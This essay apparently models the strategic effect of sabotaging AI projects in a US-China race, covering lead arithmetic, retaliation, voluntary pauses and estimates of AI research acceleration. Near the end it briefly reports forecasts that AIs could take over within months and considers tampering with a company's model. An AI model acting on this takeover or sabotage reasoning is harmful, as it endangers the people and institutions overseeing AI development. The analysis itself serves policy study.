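To take first place, China would have to delay the first company by more than six months, the second by more than four and the third by more than three. If each operation had a 50% chance of success and they were independent, there would be a one in eight chance that all three succeeded. An attack on something the companies share, such as a common server component or the factories that make their chips, could improve those odds considerably.

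Merging the American companies would remove this protection. A merged project might be faster, and if it were eight months ahead of China instead of six, China would have to delay it for longer. But China would have only one project to delay instead of three. Whether the merger made the lead safer would depend on how much better a government could defend one project than three.

In *AI 2027*, China merges its AI companies in a way that still gives them some protection from sabotage. The companies start exchanging ideas in mid-2026, and by the end of the year they are sharing model weights and dividing work among each other's data centers. If an attack disabled one company's site, the others would already have its latest model. American companies keep their models from one another, so an attack on the leader would deprive the country of whatever only the leader had.

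A delay as short as a three-week outage would not put China ahead of the US, but it could easily change which American company got to AGI first. That might matter a lot for safety if one company were much more careful than its rivals.

### When both sides attack

If both projects suffer sabotage, with slowdown rates *s*ₚ for the pursuer and *s*ₗ for the leader, the lead grows by

(*s*ₚ − *s*ₗ)*T*

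months of work.

Equal slowdowns cancel out in this formula, but they lengthen the lead in calendar time. If both sides lose 30 percent of their speed, two months of work take 2.9 months, so a pursuer two months behind would need almost an extra month to reach the leader's position. A seven-month gap would take ten months to close. Long, evenly matched sabotage would therefore give the leader more time to be careful, if it wanted to be.

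Retaliation also makes the leader less likely to lose first place. Suppose both countries attack in the nine-case example, and the pursuer's delay has the same three possible values as the leader's. There are now 27 cases, and the pursuer gets ahead in only four of them, or 15 percent instead of 22. The leader loses only when it suffers the six-month delay and its own attack causes little delay.

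This assumes that the counterattack comes in time. If the leader needed three months to work out who had attacked it and another month to respond, a two-month lead could be gone before the counterattack had any effect. A leader could avoid this by attacking first or by sabotaging its rival continuously, but either choice might start a conflict that the rival was not planning.

### When a shorter delay is enough

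A delay can matter even if the leader still finishes first. Suppose the leader needs *K* months alone with its new AI to turn it into an advantage nobody can challenge, perhaps by building better missile defenses or taking control of its rival's networks. If its lead is *L* months, and *L* is greater than *K*, any delay longer than *L* − *K* leaves it too little time to do this.

If *K*, the smallest lead that would be decisive, is six months, a delay of just over one month would be enough to offset a seven-month lead. If *K* is two months, the delay would have to be more than five months. If *K* is a year, a seven-month lead would not be decisive anyway, so the attack would be pointless. Nobody has a good estimate of *K*, so a frightened enough government might attack in the hope that a short delay would be enough.

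The pursuer can also use the delay to make *K* longer. Wildeford and Delaney think that a country without superintelligence could probably harden its nuclear forces enough to survive an AI-assisted first strike. If the hardening needed another six weeks, a six-week delay could preserve the country's deterrent without bringing it any closer to AGI.

Short delays might also give the attacker time to strike again. If a superintelligent AI could block all further sabotage, as Mazarr suggests, the attacker has to carry out all its sabotage before the leader builds one. Suppose the leader is three months from building it and the attacker needs four months to prepare its next operation. An attack now that delays the leader by six weeks would leave time for that operation. Each delay is much shorter than the lead, but together they could exceed it.

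A delay could also leave time for a deal. If the leader would finish in nine months and negotiators need a year, a three-month delay would be enough, even if the leader is seven months ahead and would still finish first. Lifland and colleagues want the companies to pause and governments to negotiate an international agreement afterward. Sabotage could provide some of the time needed for negotiations, but it could just as well end them, since the victim might no longer trust the other side.

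Companies might instead slow down voluntarily. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a shared measure of progress for this purpose. It is based on the *loss* in pretraining, which is the size of a model's errors as it learns to predict text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains that companies would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models.

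If Chinese companies didn't join, an American pause of this kind would reduce the lead as sabotage would, by up to a month for every month of waiting. But it might reduce the lead less than sabotage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), drawing on Anthropic's response, points out that a company that has reached the limit can spend the wait finding better ways to train models. A company that had lost a data center to sabotage could do some of the same work if it had enough computers left for experiments.

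### Whether a month now counts for more

If AI research is speeding up, a lead of a few months contains more progress than it used to. The most dramatic evidence of this speedup comes from data that Pachocki published on 13 OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is seven times as fast. At the new rate, a two-month lead contains as much improvement as 14 months did before, and a seven-month lead contains more than four years' worth.

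There are good reasons not to take this literally. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of ordinary research progress at once, helped by computing power it had not yet used. If so, the jump was partly catching up and may not last. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

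Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica reports that GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which models learn from the results of their attempts. Broader measures don't show the same break in the trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suspects that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, but this is only a hypothesis.

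Mowshowitz points out that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and that OpenAI made nearly all its progress in that period through later stages of training. OpenAI stayed among the leaders throughout. Sabotage didn't cause this, but it suggests that a project can lose one route to better models for years and still keep up by another. If gw is right, OpenAI also recovered much of the missing progress within months of fixing its pretraining. Sabotage that blocks only one part of a project might therefore delay the project for much less time than the blockage lasts.

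Capability scores at Anthropic are probably a better guide to the current pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result properly.

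At these speeds, a seven-month lead equals 10 to 14 months of progress at the old pace. A pursuer that had not sped up would need that long to cover it, so stopping the leader for seven months would leave the pursuer three to seven months short. But a pursuer that had sped up as much as the leader would need only seven months. scaling01 estimates that Chinese companies' scores have been rising faster than American companies' since the autumn of 2025, so the Chinese companies don't seem to be stuck at the old pace. For now, a month of delay probably still cancels about a month of the Chinese lag.

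This could change quickly. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the use of AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speed the *AI 2027* scenario reaches five months later. They expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than its human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

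Their methods give different dates, and the date strongly affects what sabotage can do. The table applies the formula *L*/(*W* + *L*), where *W* is the number of months the leader still needs, to a campaign starting in December 2026. It assumes that both projects move at the same speed.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Slowdown that cancels a two-month lead | Slowdown that cancels a seven-month lead |
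|---|---|---|---|
| The group's full model, fitted to the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 | 50% | 78% |
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgment | September 2027 | 18% | 44% |
| Extending what staff report about AI's help | Mid-2028 | 10% | 28% |

The February date is the least convincing, because the group's model gives later dates when also fitted to the slower progress of May 2026. The forecasts are also unstable. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. A group that was so surprised within three months could be wrong again, in either direction.

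Others expect even less time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, though it also lists many skeptics. If AIs took over in June 2027, a Chinese project seven months behind would not yet have reached the same point, and it would matter little which country had been ahead.

Faster research may also make projects easier to disrupt. A company whose research is 1.7 times as fast with AI would lose about 41 percent of its speed if it stopped trusting its models and banned them from research. A three-month ban would set it back about five weeks. The true loss might be larger because, as Cotra explains, AI has already helped researchers find the easier improvements, and people working without it would have to look for harder ones. A rumor that someone had tampered with a company's best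 model would barely have slowed its researchers a few years ago, but in late 2026 it might slow them as much as the cyberwar that Dean forecast for DeepCent.
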